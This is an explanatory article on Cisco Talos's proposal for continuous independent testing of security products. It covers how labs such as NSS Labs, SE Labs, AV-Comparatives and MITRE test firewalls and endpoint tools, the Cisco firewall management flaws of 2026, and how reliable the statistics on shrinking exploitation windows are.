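# Cisco Talos's proposal for continuous independent testing of security products

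## What did Cisco Talos propose?

On 1 December 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network and security company Cisco, proposed that outside organisations test security products continuously instead of at intervals. A security product is anything a company sells to prevent, detect or contain attacks on computer systems, such as a firewall or a program that monitors a laptop for malicious software. A small industry already does third-party testing, in which the tester neither makes nor buys the product. Talos calls its model continuous independent assurance. In engineering, "assurance" means confidence, based on evidence, that a product does what its maker claims.

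In *The times, they are a-changing* (2026), a post on the Talos blog, Ryan Liles made the case in three short paragraphs and attached a longer paper that contains the model. This account is based on the post.

### The argument

Liles begins with the attackers. He thinks AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to plan and carry out a task in many steps, change how people find vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use), validate them and turn them into weapons. Validation means showing that an attacker could actually use a reported flaw, since a bug report may describe a fault that no attacker could reach. The usual proof is an exploit, which is code or a method that makes use of the vulnerability.

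If agents do much of this work, an attacker needs less expertise and less effort. Defenders then come under pressure from two directions, because agents keep getting more capable while "exploitation windows" shrink, that is, while attackers take less time to make use of a flaw. Liles concludes that independent evaluation "matters now more than ever", and he names three things it can measure:

- how well vendors' products work in environments representative of their customers' own;
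- whether fixes work once they are in place;
- how quickly defences respond to an attack and contain it, meaning that they keep it from spreading or doing further harm after it has got in.

Liles says the paper covers existing practice and then the proposed model, whose two main ideas are adaptive testing and repeatable evidence. In adaptive testing, the tester chooses each attack based on how the product responded to the last one. Repeatable evidence means test records complete enough for someone else to rerun the test and check the result. Liles adds that research still has to establish "what works and what it costs to sustain". Talos does not claim to know that continuous testing works or is better value than periodic testing.

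Liles also moves rather quickly from his premises to his conclusion. Faster attackers give a vendor a reason to test more often, but the vendor could do that in its own laboratory. A buyer who distrusts vendors has a reason to want an outside tester however slow the attackers are. Presumably the link is that a test result describes a product on one day, against that day's attacks, and loses value sooner when attacks change faster. On that reading, a buyer needs evidence that is both independent and recent, which neither the vendor's laboratory nor an annual outside test provides.

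The premises draw on what Talos staff had been reporting all autumn. In *The Good Chocolate* (2026), the Talos newsletter of 3 December, Hazel Burton summarised the case of an attack group that had left one of its own servers exposed. Talos researchers went through more than 6,000 files from the server. The group had scanned over 650,000 internet-facing systems and gained little from it. It did much better when it used language models to write and revise exploit scripts for particular n-days, which are vulnerabilities that are already public and usually have a fix, though many users have not installed it. This is decent evidence for the claim about effort but weaker evidence on expertise, since nobody knows what the same people would have managed without the models.

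Talos's own writing strongly supports the first of Liles's premises, about finding flaws. Kri Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026) reported 1,415 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's October release, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June, and attributed the rise to AI models working through decades of old code. However, attackers had used only three of the 975 vulnerabilities in the September release. Thorsten Rosendahl's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026) found a similar gap in the wider counts. CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, rose by 105 percent in a year, while KEVs, the "known exploited vulnerabilities" used in real attacks, rose by 37 percent. Counts of discoveries cannot settle the separate claim that the window is shrinking.

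### Who is speaking

Talos has a stake in how security products perform because it produces much of what a tester would examine in a Cisco product. It supplies the rules for Snort, a system that inspects network traffic for signs of known attacks. It also provides antivirus software and services that filter web addresses and email. A data sheet from Cisco (2025) lists eight such services and the products that use each one. The Cisco firewall uses five: intrusion prevention, web filtering, antivirus, malware protection, and a service that blocks malicious domain names.

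Liles's job is to get outside labs to test these products. He described it in February 2026 to Amy Ciminnisi for *Humans of Talos*, Cisco Talos' series of interviews with staff. He said Cisco can call its products the best, but "no one's going to take our word for it". He also talks to labs after a bad result, including labs that got a Cisco product without Cisco's involvement. They discuss whether the lab deployed the product correctly and whether there was a flaw in the way it ran the test.

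That experience probably explains the first item on his list. A vendor that scores badly can object that no real customer would set the product up that way, and sometimes the vendor is right. If the lab and the vendor could agree on a representative environment in advance, they would have less to argue about afterwards.

Liles joined the testing company NSS Labs in 2011 and served as its Director of Testing Services, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography *Ryan Liles*. He says the contacts he made there led to his role at Cisco. He has therefore run such tests professionally and now works for a company whose products they would grade.

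### From a flaw to an installed fix

A 2026 case from Cisco itself helps distinguish the basic terms. Administrators use Secure Firewall Management Center to run a group of Cisco firewalls. The software contained a login bypass, catalogued as CVE-2026-20079. An attacker with no password could send specially built web requests to the management interface, run scripts and gain full control of the underlying operating system. Cisco (2026) traced the flaw to a process that the software creates at startup. Its severity score was 10.0, the maximum.

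The date of *discovery* is the hardest to establish. VulDB's catalogue entry, *Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center up to 7.7.11 Web Interface authentication bypass*, dates the CVE number to 8 October 2025, 147 days before the flaw became public. But companies can reserve such numbers in batches, so this one may well have been reserved before anyone knew of the flaw.

Cisco disclosed the problem in an advisory on 4 March 2026 and released a patch, the corrected software, at the same time. There was no workaround, so only the patch fixed the problem completely, although customers who kept the management interface off the public internet were less exposed. Two days later the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in *Critical Vulnerabilities in Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center* (2026), told users to update immediately. Cale Black of the security company VulnCheck checked how many of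 these systems were reachable over the internet. One search service found about 300 and another found between 600 and 700.

Publishing a patch helps attackers as well as customers. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and Dontje notes that AI makes this comparison faster. From 4 March, CVE-2026-20079 was an n-day, a publicly known flaw, and anyone who had not installed the patch needed to do so before attackers worked out how to exploit it.

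Within 16 days, VulnCheck's researchers had built a working exploit for their customers, which they announced on 20 March in *New exploits for Cisco FMC, Cisco SD-WAN, Fortinet FortiOS, Microsoft SharePoint* (2026). They found that it worked only under two specific conditions, one of which was that the system had recently restarted. They thought these conditions might make the flaw harder to exploit in practice than its score suggests.

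Real attackers still exploited the flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Warned of Cisco Secure FMC Exploitation* (2026), Cisco added indicators of compromise to its advisory in late July. These are traces of a break-in that administrators can search for. Cisco did not say then that attacks were under way, but on 9 September it said it had learned of them in August. The same day CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its KEV list and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

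*Installation* is the last stage and the only one the customer controls. When Cisco Talos described the attacks in September, the victims were organisations that had not installed a six-month-old patch for the software. At least one attacking group had links to a state.

### Two clocks

Liles does not define "exploitation window", and people in the field use the phrase loosely. Here it means the time from a vulnerability's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack. For CVE-2026-20079, that was between 150 and 180 days, depending on when in August Cisco received the first report. The true interval may be shorter, because an earlier attack could have gone unnoticed, and the indicators Cisco published in July leave some room to suspect one.

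How long a given system stays unpatched is a different quantity. It runs from when the fix becomes available to when the owner installs it, so it varies by customer. An administrator who followed the Singapore agency's advice the day it was issued was exposed for two days, while one who had still not installed the fix when Cisco announced the attacks had been exposed for 189 days.

The distinction matters for Liles's argument because a shrinking window hurts some organisations more than others. An organisation that always patches within a week is no worse off if the window falls from five months to five weeks, but it becomes much more exposed if the window falls to five days. An organisation that takes a year to patch was already exposed. There seem to be many of these, since about a third of the exploited vulnerabilities in Rosendahl's count date from 2025 or earlier. They mainly need to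 install the fixes, and better evidence about security products would help them only slightly.

Prompt patching cannot protect customers from a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. Also on 4 March, Cisco disclosed a second flaw in the same software, CVE-2026-20131, which also scored 10.0. Amazon's security staff later found that a ransomware gang had been using it since 26 January, as The Record reported in *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure*. The exploitation window was therefore minus 37 days, during which customers had no patch to install. Cisco had found the flaw through its own security testing, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco FMC flaw was exploited by Interlock weeks before patch (CVE-2026-20131)*, but the gang seems to have found it first. Cisco confirmed the attacks on 18 March and CISA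 listed the flaw a day later, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026).

### What a tester could have measured

The two flaws call for quite different tests, and between them they give some content to Liles's list.

If a lab had tried VulnCheck's exploit for the login bypass on a management server that had been running for a month without a restart, the attack would have failed, because it needs a recent restart. The lab might then have recorded the product as safe. But administrators do restart their servers, for example to install updates. A representative environment therefore has to include what people do to a system over time as well as how they first configure it.

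The second item, whether fixes work, is complicated by how fixes arrive. In September Cisco told customers to apply the available hotfixes, and promised a "hardening release" the following week that would combine them with fixes for other flaws its staff had found. Testers who checked the product on 9 September and ten days later could have been testing different software. Attackers also combined flaws. One group used the login bypass with CVE-2026-20316, which lets an outsider log in to a low-privileged account and scores only 5.3 on the severity scale. A lab that tested each fix separately, or skipped flaws without high severity scores, would have missed the combination.

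Only the third item helps with the zero-day. No fix existed, so the outcome depended on whether something else in the victim's network detected the intruder, and how soon it cut the intruder off. The firewall and its management software can have vulnerabilities themselves, but they should also catch attacks on vulnerabilities elsewhere. Talos lists six Snort rules that detect attempts to exploit the login bypass, so customers who could not patch at once had some protection. A lab could test those rules by running the exploit against them, then altering it slightly and running it again.

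## How do outside labs test security products today?

A few laboratories do most of the public testing of security products. Liles told Ciminnisi that the field is so small that people meet the same colleagues again and again throughout their careers. The labs attack different kinds of products and measure different things, but they follow roughly the same steps.

### One firewall test from start to finish

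A firewall sits between a company's network and the internet and decides what may pass. In the third quarter of 2025, NSS Labs (2025), a testing company in Texas, compared seven firewalls at the request of CyberRatings.org, a nonprofit that publishes such results for free. The lab chose the products based on market presence, attention from analysts, requests from buyers and how prominent the vendors' marketing claims were. Vendors could not pay to be included or excluded.

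Choosing a product to test means choosing an exact version of it. The Palo Alto Networks firewall ran version 11.2.8 of the company's operating system. Version 11.2.10, available soon after the test, corrected the faults the lab had found and passed a retest, according to press coverage collected in NSS Labs' *CYBER WISEGUYS*.

Next the lab has to choose the configuration, which can change the results. In 2024 CyberRatings.org tested several cloud services that filter employees' web traffic, using their default settings. According to *CyberRatings.org Publishes Security Service Edge (SSE) Mini-Test Results*, minor changes to those settings sometimes raised the share of malware blocked from zero to more than 90 percent on average. For the firewalls, the lab followed the vendors' recommended practice, with attack blocking, decryption and logging switched on, and measured speed with the same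 settings. Otherwise a vendor could offer one configuration that blocks well and another that runs fast, and no customer would get both at once.

The lab then assembled 3,326 exploits and 11,311 pieces of malware from active campaigns. To see what the firewalls would block by mistake, it also drew 6,481 samples of harmless traffic from a collection of about 100,000. That collection leaves out things like game cheats and cracked software, which a firewall might reasonably block.

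The lab also tried to disguise its attacks. Networks routinely split data into segments, and an attacker can split an exploit so that no single segment looks suspicious. A firewall that doesn't reassemble the segments correctly will let the exploit through. Testers call such tricks evasions, and the lab tried 5,752 variations in 53 categories.

The lab put each firewall between a trusted and an untrusted network, sent the attacks and harmless samples through it, and recorded what came out. Because some firewalls adjust their own settings in response to traffic, the lab sent the harmless samples before, during and after the attacks, and counted a mistake if the firewall blocked a sample even once.

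The published scores fit a simple formula:

effectiveness = ½ × (malware blocked × resistance to malware evasions + exploits blocked × resistance to exploit evasions)

All seven products resisted every malware evasion, so only the exploit evasions made a difference.

| Firewall vendor | Malware blocked | Exploits blocked | Resistance to exploit evasions | Effectiveness | False-positive accuracy | Rating |
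|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | 99.28% | 99.91% | 100% | 99.59% | 99.35% | Recommended |
| Cisco | 77.49% | 92.99% | 40% | 57.34% | 79.94% | Caution |
| Forcepoint | 99.94% | 99.13% | 100% | 99.53% | 95.22% | Neutral |
| Fortinet | 98.48% | 100% | 60% | 79.24% | 99.41% | Caution |
| Juniper Networks | 98.71% | 99.61% | 100% | 99.16% | 98.43% | Recommended |
| Palo Alto Networks | 92.74% | 99.37% | 0% | 46.37% | 99.66% | Caution |
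| Versa Networks | 99.01% | 99.85% | 100% | 99.43% | 99.63% | Recommended |

This ranking depends mostly on how well products resist evasions. Each product starts with 100 percent resistance and loses points for every category it fails, including 40 for the segment trick alone. Palo Alto Networks lost all its points, and its effectiveness fell from about 96 percent to 46. The lab penalizes evasions heavily because one working evasion lets an attacker reuse whole categories of exploits. That reason justifies a heavy penalty, but the penalty means that 46 percent is not the share of attacks the firewall would stop. An attacker who sent the same exploits without disguising them would have failed more than 99 percent of the time.

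Cisco's result is relevant to Talos's worry about recency. Its firewall blocked about 96 percent of the exploits for vulnerabilities from 2016 or earlier, 70 percent of those from 2024, and 50 percent of those from 2025. The other six firewalls blocked every exploit from 2025. Cisco's 2025 figure is exactly half, which may well mean there were very few samples from that year, so the 2024 figure is probably more reliable. Cisco was also the only vendor whose price the lab took from online shops without the vendor's confirmation, which suggests Cisco had little involvement in the test.

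A product's rating also depends on which rivals the lab chooses to test. To earn "Recommended", a product must beat the group's average on both effectiveness and false-positive accuracy, which measures how well it leaves harmless traffic alone. Cisco's score pulled the average accuracy down to about 96 percent. Without Cisco, the average would have been 98.6 percent, and Juniper, at 98.43 percent, would have dropped to "Neutral" with the same product.

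Vendors usually get a chance to object before publication. Sophos, a British security vendor, says in its *Principles of Third-Party Testing* that vendors deserve an opportunity to guide and verify the setup, and to review and dispute the results. Corrections do seem to happen late. Check Point's website also carries a version of NSS Labs' *Enterprise Firewall Comparative Test Report* (2025) marked "confidential", with 6,603 harmless samples instead of the 6,481 in the unmarked version. In the confidential version, Forcepoint's false-positive accuracy is three points lower, at 92.11 percent, and Fortinet blocks 99.82 percent of exploits instead of all of them. The ratings are the same in both. Perhaps vendors persuaded the lab to throw out some bad samples, but neither version explains the changes, so a buyer cannot tell which results changed because of an objection, or which vendor made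 it.

### Why a block rate needs a second number

The lab counts false positives, the harmless items a product blocks by mistake, because a firewall that blocked all traffic would stop every attack but be useless.

The effect is larger than it looks from the percentages, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Suppose a company's firewall handles a million connections a day, of which 100 are attacks. Firewall A blocks 99 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless connections. Firewall B blocks 95 percent of attacks but wrongly blocks only 0.1 percent of harmless connections.

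| | Firewall A | Firewall B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 99 | 95 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless connections blocked | 19,998 | 1,000 |
| Share of blocked connections that were attacks | 0.5% | 8.7% |

Judged on block rate alone, A is better because it stops four more attacks. But it also causes about 19,000 extra interruptions a day, and somebody has to deal with the complaints. Sooner or later an administrator will loosen the settings or switch off a feature, and then the 99 percent block rate will no longer apply to the firewall the company runs. NSS Labs gives much the same reason for measuring false positives.

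A false-positive rate means just as little by itself. In the 2024 test of web filters, Check Point's service with its default settings got a perfect false-positive score because it blocked no harmless files, but it also blocked no malware.

Even a pair of rates leaves out how much each mistake matters. SE Labs, a testing company in London, weights errors on harmless programs by how common the program is. Its *Enterprise Advanced Security Testing Methodology* (2022) gives the most widely used applications a weight of five and the rarest, such as a script that a company wrote for itself, a weight of one. These weights make sense for an average customer, but a company that runs its factory on its own scripts might want them reversed.

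### From single files to whole attacks

The firewall comparison tests products on thousands of separate samples, each of which the product blocks or lets through. A more recent test of this kind covers only Zscaler's Zero Trust Exchange, a cloud service that inspects what a company's employees send and receive over the internet. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) rates the service's security effectiveness at 98.85 percent. The lab used recommended or default settings and did not tell Zscaler in advance which attacks it would run. The service resisted all 583 disguised attacks, so its overall score is the average of its block rates for exploits (99.05 percent) and malware (98.65 percent). It wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 harmless samples.

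The lab reports that the service blocked 311 of 317 exploits, which is 98.1 percent, but it gives the rate as 99.05 percent. It also says that all the misses were among low-severity exploits, of which the service blocked 98.26 percent. Six misses at that rate would require about 345 low-severity exploits, more than there were in the whole test. Three misses would fit both of the lab's percentages, so "311" is most likely a misprint for 314, and the headline figure of 99.05 percent is correct. The error is small, but readers can only catch such errors if a lab publishes its counts along with its percentages. Publishing both is a modest version of the repeatable evidence that Liles wants.

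The lab ran the Zscaler test with an early version of a new method. It plans to test other vendors' services with the method too, but for now there is little to compare the score with. In April 2026 NSS Labs also published a method for testing products that protect companies' AI systems, such as by filtering out malicious instructions. This method uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. No vendor is likely to offer every function it covers, so the lab tests each product only on the features in its public documentation. This is fair to the vendors but will make the results harder to rank.

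Endpoint products, which run on the laptop or server they protect, have the longest history of regular testing. AV-TEST in Germany has for years scored them in two-month rounds on protection, how much they slow a computer down, and false alarms. AV-Comparatives in Innsbruck runs its own series for business products and publishes results every six months. Its *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) begins with the March 2026 breach at the medical device maker Stryker, in which hackers linked to Iran did not need a sophisticated zero-day. Ordinary attacks cause plenty of damage, and these tests are good at checking products against a steady supply of ordinary samples.

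Tests with large samples are less useful for judging protection against a patient intruder who picks each tool by hand, so AV-Comparatives runs a separate exercise for that. In its *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 Enterprise* (2025), testers carried out 15 targeted attacks manually. They counted a machine as compromised once they had a stable remote connection that gave them full control, and they gave credit only for protection, not for detection. This approach is more realistic but less precise, because each of the 15 attacks is worth almost seven percentage points. A product that stops 90 percent of such attacks in the long run would still have about a one in five chance of stopping all 15, if the attacks were independent. Vendors of consumer products could also opt out before the parallel test for home users began, according to AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025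 Consumer* (2025). Some were still improving their products for it, so the products that were tested may be better than average.

MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, goes further and replays a known group's whole campaign. It maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory. For the ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE picks one or more real groups, works out from public reports what each did and in what order, and carries out the same steps against a network monitored by a vendor's product. Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025), a participant's account, describes a yearly exercise that vendors sign up for, in which the attack runs from the first break-in to the final damage. MITRE publishes the results.

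Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said in 2025 that the team tries to make the test harder every year. That may well be good for the products, but it makes results hard to compare from year to year, because a lower score could reflect a worse product or a harder test. Several large vendors did not take part in 2025, and some earlier participants have since joined a newer programme in London.

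### PIVOT

SE Labs unveiled PIVOT, short for "Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics", on 15 September 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, names Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants. A team of hackers at the lab in Wimbledon began attacking their products in July. Testing is scheduled to end in October, and the results are due in January 2027.

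SE Labs' *Inside the PIVOT Pilot* describes each attack as a complete chain in which the testers map the network, gain higher privileges, move from one machine to another and try to steal data. They often use no malware, because real intruders increasingly work with the administrative tools already on the system, and a fraudulent email may contain only text. During the pilot, vendors could not adjust their products except by installing updates that went to all their customers. The lab also keeps the names of the groups it imitates secret until testing ends, according to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*. A vendor that knew the names could look up the groups' habits and prepare for exactly those.

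Many products can truthfully claim to have "detected" an attack, and PIVOT tries to separate the different things this can mean. Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment. The program installs itself, steals an administrator's password and uses it to reach the file server. One product identifies the program as malicious and raises an alert. Another stops the program before it reaches the password. A third sends repeated alerts while the intruder continues to the file server. A lab that only counts alerts may rank the third product highest.

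PIVOT builds on the lab's older Advanced Security method, the 2022 version of which scores the distinction numerically. A product that is supposed to block attacks starts each test case with four points and loses points as the attacker progresses. It loses half a point if the malicious file gets onto the machine, another half if the file runs, one point if the attacker takes a harmful action on that machine, and two if the attacker gains higher privileges. It loses five more in total for the later stages, in which the attacker uses those privileges and spreads to a second machine, so its score is minus five if the attack fully succeeds. The lab will waive a penalty if the product removes the file within 60 seconds and the file has done no damage.

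SE Labs uses different scoring rules for products that only detect attacks. It sorts the stages into four groups worth ten points each, and one detection anywhere in a group earns all ten. A product can therefore get 30 of 40 points by detecting three of the seven stages. The third product in the example, which reports everything and stops nothing, would get the full 40 points under these rules and minus five under the other rules. Each product's type is fixed before the test starts, and a buyer comparing scores needs to know it.

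An alert is still useful if somebody acts on it, and a company whose security staff monitor alerts overnight can do more with one than a company whose staff go home at six. PIVOT makes some allowance for this. It also looks at what defenders can understand during and after an attack, including how clearly the product's reports and dashboards present it. This is harder to score than whether the product blocked a file, because it depends on who is reading.

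SE Labs will let analysts from Gartner and Forrester, two firms whose advice guides a lot of corporate buying, examine the underlying evidence before publication. When the pilot of this testing ended, SE Labs announced that Cisco had taken part, along with Trend Micro and four of the five vendors above, on the understanding that the results would stay private. The lab has not named Cisco as a participant in the public round, but its lists may be incomplete.

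### What makes a test fair

AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, is one of two industry bodies that try to set rules for these tests. Its members include both labs and vendors, and its standard deals mainly with procedure. A lab publishes a plan before testing, notifies the vendors whose products it will test, and gives them a chance to comment on the findings. AMTSO then checks whether the lab kept to its plan. SE Labs' *Advanced Security Test Report* (2025) describes AMTSO certification as meaning that the lab says what it is going to do, does it, and can prove it.

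Announcing a test plan in advance is a check on the lab's honesty more than on the quality of its test. A lab could announce weak attacks, run only those, and pass the check. But without an advance plan, a lab could drop an awkward product or change its scoring weights after seeing the results, and nobody outside would know.

NetSecOPEN covers network products such as firewalls. Its *What Every Enterprise Should Know About Security Product Testing* (2022) presents open testing as a way for companies to get less biased information before they buy. Open testing uses a public method that anyone with the equipment can follow. The internet's main standards body published the group's method in 2023 as RFC 9411. It mainly covers speed, and it lists the security features that must be on during measurements, which addresses the old trick of quoting a firewall's speed with its protections off.

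Neither body can fully settle who should configure the product. Sophos wants settings that are either optimal or equivalent for all vendors, such as having everyone use the defaults or having every vendor set up its own product to reflect best practice. These two approaches could produce very different winners, because a busy customer gets the defaults, while a vendor's own engineers can get the best out of the product, at a level few customers will ever see.

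### How much of this exists already

Labs already make parts of all three measurements that Liles asks for. They cover containment best. SE Labs' points depend on how far the intruder gets, and MITRE and PIVOT follow an attack past the first machine. Labs measure speed of response less, though SE Labs' 60-second rule is one example. AV-TEST's *Evaluation of Netskope Intelligent Security Service Edge* (2022), which the vendor Netskope paid for, reports how well the product blocked malicious web addresses at "time zero" and again four hours later. That shows how quickly the vendor reacts to new threats, but not how quickly a product cuts off an intruder who is already inside.

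Representative environments are less common in public tests, because a lab builds one network and customers' networks differ. A lab can instead test a customer's own setup. *CyberRatings.org Announces "Spot Check" for Security Service Edge (SSE)* (2024) describes a service that adds a pretend employee to a company's web-filtering policy and then tries to download malware as that employee. The results apply only to that company.

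To check whether fixes work, the labs mostly retest a product after the vendor has corrected a weakness they found. The tests described here send attacks through a security product or at the machines behind it. None seems to try to break into the product itself, a gap that ought to interest Cisco. The firewall comparison would not have found the login bypass in Cisco's firewall management software, however good the samples were.

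As for how often they run, several tests already cover much of the year:

| Test | What the lab does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| NSS Labs, firewall comparison | Sends thousands of separate attacks and harmless samples through each product | Occasional rounds |
| AV-TEST, endpoint products | Scores protection, speed and false alarms | Every two months |
| SE Labs, endpoint products | Attacks protected computers | Every quarter |
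| AV-Comparatives, targeted attacks | Carries out 15 attacks by hand | Once a year |
| MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations | Replays the campaigns of known groups | Once a year |
| SE Labs, PIVOT | Runs complete attack chains | First public round July to October 2026 |

Even when a lab tests every quarter, buyers must wait for the results to be published. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists results for products from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Sophos and others, and gives a publication date of 19 May, seven weeks after the quarter ended. If the lab tested throughout the quarter, its oldest findings were more than four months old when buyers first saw them. For PIVOT, the gap will be three to six months.

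Minion, a commercial service that NSS Labs launched in August 2025, is the closest existing match to Talos's proposal. The lab remotely runs malware, exploits, evasions and harmless samples against a client's security products, and the client can follow the results as they come in. In April 2026, nearly eight months before the Talos post, the lab, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argued in *When AI Finds Every Bug* that AI had made "continuous validation" of this kind a necessity. Its clients are companies that use the products, service providers that resell them and vendors that make them. These paying clients get the newest results, while other buyers wait for the next public round of tests.

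## Are vulnerabilities exploited faster, and is AI the cause?

If attackers' methods haven't changed in four months, a test result that reaches buyers four months late is still nearly as useful. Talos's case for continuous testing therefore depends on Liles's premise that exploitation windows are shrinking and that AI agents are the cause. Most of the many 2026 figures that seem to support this premise measure something other than the exploitation window.

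### More flaws, more attacks, faster attacks

The claim that AI has made vulnerabilities more dangerous can mean that people find more of them, that attackers exploit more of them, or that attackers exploit them sooner after disclosure. Any one of these can happen without the other two. Suppose vendors disclose 1,000 flaws one year and attackers exploit ten of them, typically 60 days after disclosure. If vendors disclose 2,000 the next year and attackers again exploit ten after 60 days, only the number of flaws found has changed. If attackers exploit 20 after 60 days, defenders have more urgent patches to install but the same time to install each one. Defenders have less time per patch only if attackers exploit flaws sooner, say after 30 days, and that could happen in a year when vendors disclose fewer flaws.

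Vulnerability discovery has risen. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported a total of more than 67,000 by late September and a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year.

Microsoft's monthly releases grew even faster, and by October they were more than ten times as large as before June. Brinqa (2026), a security company, found that August's release was 30 percent smaller than July's, though still twice as large as June's. Counters disagree about what to include, and three of them put August at 398, 418 and 421, but these differences are small next to a tenfold rise. Dontje thinks the numbers may eventually fall, once AI models have worked through the backlog of old code and developers use them to check new code as they write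 it.

Exploitation has risen by much less. Rosendahl points out that KEVs rose 37 percent after rising 30 percent the year before, so the 2026 increase is only slightly larger. Google's own count rose more, from about 11 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 (127 in total) to about 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026 (141 in total). Even so, Markovic says Google had seen attacks on only one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed this year.

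None of this says how soon the attacks came.

### What distorts the window

Researchers measure the window by averaging the time from disclosure to the first known attack across many exploited vulnerabilities. This average can fall for several reasons even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

The 80-day median covers only flaws that somebody has exploited. Attackers do not exploit most new flaws, so customers cannot treat 80 days as the time they have before an attack on a typical one. The share of all new flaws that attackers exploit within a week or a month would be more useful to customers, but few organisations publish it.

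Zero-days cause a different problem, because their windows are negative. If attackers exploit five flaws 30 days before the patch and another five 60 days after it, the mean window is 15 days. If the next year has seven zero-days and three n-days with the same timing, the mean drops to minus 3 days, although attackers exploited the n-days no sooner.

The recorded date of the first attack is the date of the earliest attack anyone has noticed, so better detection can make attackers look faster. The zero-day in Cisco's firewall management software had a window of plus 14 days based on the day Cisco confirmed the attacks. The window changed to minus 37 days when Amazon discovered earlier attacks.

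Recent flaws have also had less time in which attackers could exploit them. If a researcher in December 2026 compares flaws published in 2020 with flaws published in 2026, the older group will include some that attackers first exploited in 2024, while any exploited flaw in the newer group will have been exploited within a year of publication. The newer group will therefore look faster even if attackers have not sped up.

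Researchers can avoid this by grouping flaws by when they were first attacked instead of when they became public. But then growth in the number of published flaws can lower the median age of newly exploited ones, even if attackers are no faster. Suppose that for every 1,000 flaws published, attackers start using ten in the same year and ten more two years later. While vendors publish 1,000 a year, half of the newly exploited flaws are new and half are two years old. If vendors then publish 2,000 in a year, attackers start using 20 new flaws that year but still only ten old ones. CVE numbers have roughly doubled in a year, so this effect could well be large in 2026.

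Even the starting date is debatable. VulnCheck uses the day the CVE entry appears, but its researcher Patrick Garrity admitted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that this is a simplification, since a flaw can also become public through an advisory.

### The newest measurements

Several organisations have published figures on exploitation this year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident response business, Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities for which VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation between January and June 2026. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives the security vendor's figures for 2025, and Rosendahl's count for Talos runs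 to the end of September 2026.

| Source | Period | What it measures | Latest figure | Year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | 2025 | Mean time from patch to first known attack | −7 days (estimate) | −1 day |
| Garrity | First half of 2026 | Median time from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 80 days | 120 days |
| Garrity | First half of 2026 | Share of KEVs exploited by publication day | 23.43% | 28.93% |
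| Rapid7 | 2025 | Median time from publication to CISA's KEV list | 5.0 days | 8.5 days |
| Rosendahl | 2026 to September | Share of the year's KEVs listed on publication day | 29% | 27% |

The estimates range from minus 7 days to 80 mostly because they cover different flaws and count the days between different events. Rapid7 counts until CISA lists the flaw, so its figure partly measures how quickly CISA works. By that measure, the login bypass in Cisco's software took 189 days, though Cisco had learned of attacks the month before. Rapid7 also gives a mean of 28.5 days, down from 61.0. The mean could be that low only if Rapid7 left out nearly all the flaws that were already years old when attackers first used them, and VulnCheck's list has a great many of those.

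Mandiant's series on average time to exploitation is probably the most quoted. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) lists averages of 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023, before the figure went negative. Kutscher takes the latest figure to mean that exploitation now routinely begins before there is a patch. This is true of the flaws Google tracks, because most of them are zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, when Google's total for exploited vulnerabilities was 127. A mean over such a sample is a poor guide to how long a customer has to install a patch once it comes out.

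Zero-days have not risen steadily either, so they do not explain the trend. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and describe the numbers as stabilising. The average may have fallen since 2023 because attackers exploited n-days sooner, because the count included fewer slow cases, or because investigators traced zero-day attacks further back, but the published average does not show which.

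VulnCheck's figures are more useful because the full study breaks them down. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) come to this:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication day or earlier | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
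| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

In both periods, attackers had begun exploiting 38 or 39 percent of the flaws within 31 days of publication, so the drop in the median from 120 days to 80 comes from flaws exploited later than that. Flaws more than a year old became a smaller share of the total. A fast-growing catalogue would produce that change by itself, so the lower median is weak evidence that attackers have become faster.

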